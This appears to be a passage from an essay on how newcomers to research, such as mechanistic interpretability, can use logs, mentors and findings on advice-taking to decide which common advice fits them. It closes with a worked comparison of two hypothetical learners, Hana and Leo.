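Finishing a project may not be enough to reveal a fault. Zell and Krizan found that people judged themselves hardly any more accurately after a task (0.29) than before it (0.27). They suggest that people with a low opinion of themselves find a task harder than equally successful people with a high one, so the experience tends to confirm what they already believed. Before starting a project, a newcomer can guard against this by writing down the expected result and the reasons that would justify stopping, then comparing the post-mortem with that note.

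Short projects also provide evidence faster. Suppose that researchers with no particular problem drop 30% of their projects before running the planned test. A newcomer who has dropped one project this way has learned very little about whether they have a problem. But researchers without a problem would drop at least four out of five projects only about 3% of the time, so a newcomer who has done so probably has a habit worth changing. Five one-week projects could show this in little more than a month, while five six-month projects would take two and a half years. The newcomer should decide beforehand what to count, because anyone who checks a log for enough different faults will find one by chance.

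A record helps only if someone acts on it. In *Every thought about giving and taking advice I've ever had*, a blogger recalls advising a friend to write about the situations in which they started procrastinating. The friend tried it a couple of times, found it useless and gave up. The friend's notes only described what had happened. In their own notes, the blogger also writes down a possible cause and a specific action for next time. They set a reminder to check a week later whether they took that action, and they reread each note after a month. A weekly review could easily fail in the same way as the friend's notes if a newcomer writes "read too much again" every Friday without deciding what to do on Monday.

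### Asking someone who has watched

A mentor can compare a newcomer with other people, which the newcomer can't do from a log alone. The 30% in the example was invented, and a newcomer can't know the real figure, but a mentor who has supervised twenty beginners may have a fair idea of it. The mentor's remarks also largely avoid self-selection, since the newcomer didn't pick them out of a hundred posts because they sounded appealing.

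But the mentor needs to have seen the work, and Nanda, for example, often doesn't read his mentees' code. A mentor who hears only a mentee's account of the week partly relies on the mentee's self-assessment, so it helps if the mentee brings the log, the plan and the abandoned notebooks to the meeting.

It also helps to ask questions that are hard to answer with polite praise. "How am I doing?" invites praise, and Zell and Krizan point out that people tend to take praise as evidence of ability rather than an attempt to be liked. "Do I drop projects sooner than other people you've supervised?" has a definite answer. The blogger also suggests asking advisers what advice they are afraid to give because you might blame them if it failed.

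Mentors can be wrong too. Zell and Krizan suggest that the correlation with subjective scores may be lower because supervisors and teachers have their own biases. If a mentor says that a newcomer gives up too early and the newcomer disagrees, they can look together at why each of the last few projects ended.

### When two advisers disagree

A newcomer with a good mentor will still come across advice that contradicts the mentor's. Experiments suggest that people give other people's opinions too little weight. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them another student's guess for each, and let them revise their answers, with a possible bonus for accuracy. On average, they moved only 27% of the way towards the other student's guess. Giving both guesses equal weight would have meant moving halfway. Yaniv attributes this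 to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. In further studies, people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own guess.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, also found that people discount advice, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. A newcomer who sees a mentor make one bad prediction may therefore trust the mentor too little afterwards.

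*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the adviser's when the adviser's description suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. A newcomer should often move further. If both people's estimates are unbiased and independent, and the variance of the adviser's errors is a third of the newcomer's, the best estimate is 75% of the way from the newcomer's to the adviser's (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015, *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*).

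If a newcomer can't tell which of two people knows more, averaging their estimates usually works better than choosing one. In Yaniv's example, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and an adviser guesses 1830. It opened in 1869, so the guesses are off by 36 and 39 years, while their average is off by a year and a half. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* explains that whenever two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, their average has a smaller error than the two estimates have on average, though many people don't believe this. If both are too high or both too low, the average does as well as picking one of the two at random. Bednarik and Schultze explain that choosing is better when one person is much more accurate and easy to identify, especially if both share a bias.

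Averaging the advice suits a question such as how many weeks to spend reading. Suppose one adviser recommends two weeks and another recommends ten, and the best answer for this newcomer is five, though nobody knows that. The advisers are off by three and five weeks, but their average of six is off by only one.

Averaging can fail when advisers recommend different methods. If one recommends an interpretability experiment and the other a mathematical proof, a newcomer who gives each half the available time may finish neither, and half a proof may be useless. Averaging works when the harm from an error shrinks at least in proportion to the error. Numerical advice can also involve an all-or-nothing choice. If one adviser says to drop a project today and the other says to give it ten more weeks because the experiment takes ten weeks, stopping after five uses up half the time and produces no result.

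The newcomer can ask both advisers for a number that can be averaged, such as the probability that the method will show a specified result within two weeks. If they say 70% and 20%, the newcomer can compare the average, 45%, with the chances for other methods and then commit to one. The gap between the two answers is also a reason to run the two-week test, since the result will be some evidence about whose judgement to trust next time. If the advisers give the same probability and still disagree, they probably differ about how valuable the result would be, and the earlier test for real contradictions is more useful.

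Newcomers can also misuse a balanced collection of advice. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave people two, four or eight opinions and found that they largely ignored those furthest from their own, though ignoring those furthest from the group's consensus would have worked better. Someone who likes reading could go through guides on both sides and count only those that recommend a lot of reading. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining estimates from others. So it may help newcomers to write down their own answer and treat it as another adviser's.

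Experiments like Yaniv's use questions with known answers and advisers who have no reason to mislead anyone. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends discounting advice somewhat because trusting too much can have very bad consequences outside the laboratory. A newcomer should probably discount advice more heavily when the adviser gains from the decision, for instance by recruiting them to a project.

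### What advisers can do

Advisers can save readers some of this work by stating the goal, the reader's stage and the error they want to correct. "Move fast" could become "If you want to finish a first interpretability project, know the basic techniques, and have read for a month without running anything, start an experiment this week." Readers can check each condition against a log. Benson-Tilsen does part of this by stating his goal and assumptions before giving advice, and he sends readers to the comments for criticism.

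An adviser with a strong opinion can also describe the range of reasonable opinions first. A reader who plans to study for a year may dismiss advice to study for one month as absurd, since people give little weight to advice far from their own view. They may take it more seriously if the adviser says that experienced people recommend anything from one month to a year, then explains why they favour the short end. But readers can then pick whichever end of the range they like.

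Mentors also have to decide how specific to be. Benson-Tilsen favours abstract advice because he wants mentees to have as much freedom as possible to find new ways of thinking, with just enough of a nudge to get them started. This makes sense if the mentor doesn't know the right method either, but much less so for teaching a known technique.

Advice can go wrong even when the adviser knows the method, as it did for the friend who tried to write about procrastination. The blogger had reduced a routine with several steps to "write it down", which left out most of what made it useful. The blogger now suggests following up a conversation with a written account of how and why the advice worked for the adviser, then asking later how it went. Simple advice can still work well as a question, such as "What's your plan for doing this?", which leaves the mentee to find the method.

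Advisers should also describe what they have seen, because they may be wrong about their reasons for giving advice. The blogger's example is a chief executive who launches products out of boredom but sincerely believes that companies fail by being too cautious. A researcher who loves starting projects could likewise recommend speed without recognizing why. A newcomer learns more from "I have watched eight people get stuck on failed projects" than from a general theory of why speed matters.

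### One list, two newcomers

Suppose Hana and Leo have each spent 180 hours over six weeks learning mechanistic interpretability, and both want to finish a first small project. Hana has logged 150 hours of reading, 20 of note-taking and 10 of coding, and has run no experiments. In five weekly reviews she wrote that she would start coding after the next paper. Leo has logged 15 hours of reading and spent the rest on five projects, dropping each after about a week. He wrote down a test for each project at the start but ran only one. His notes on the other four end with a bug or a disappointing first plot.

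Hana describes herself as thorough, and Leo says that he fails fast. If they chose advice to match those descriptions, Hana would read more and Leo would start a sixth project. Their logs suggest different choices from the same list:

| Advice | Hana | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Move fast when exploring | Keep: she has run nothing in six weeks | Drop: he already starts quickly |
| Read the key papers before starting | Reverse: start now and read what the project requires | Keep: he has read very little, and a paper may explain some of his bugs |
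| Abandon a project as soon as it looks doomed | Drop: she has no project to abandon | Reverse: continue until the planned test has run |
| Write a post-mortem after every project | Keep, starting with her first project | Keep, and compare it with his original plan |
| Let a mentor choose the first project | Keep: it removes one reason to go on reading | Keep, and agree beforehand what counts as finished |
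| Stay with basic questions for as long as it takes | Drop for now: she could use it to justify more reading | Drop for now: he needs practice at getting results |

Researchers should reverse advice in small steps, because a six-week log can show the direction of someone's error more reliably than its size. Hana could limit reading to a quarter of her hours. Leo could commit to two weeks on his next project, which is still a short time to lose if the idea is bad.

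The number of projects Leo abandoned wouldn't have been enough to show which advice he needed. If he had run all five tests and each had refuted the idea, he would have been failing fast, as Nanda recommends, and should have kept following the advice to abandon doomed projects. His notes show that he usually stopped before he had learned whether the idea was wrong.

After another four weeks, they can judge the changes by whether Hana has run at least one experiment and Leo has completed the tests he planned. A good month doesn't prove that the advice was responsible. The blogger waited a few months before writing 2,000 words on how to get up with an alarm, then lost the ability and never found out why.

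If Leo now runs his tests and they keep refuting his ideas, his main difficulty may be choosing projects. He could ask a mentor to rate his ideas before he starts. Once Hana has finished a few small projects and wants to spend six months on one, she should go back to the advice she reversed and read the key papers first.
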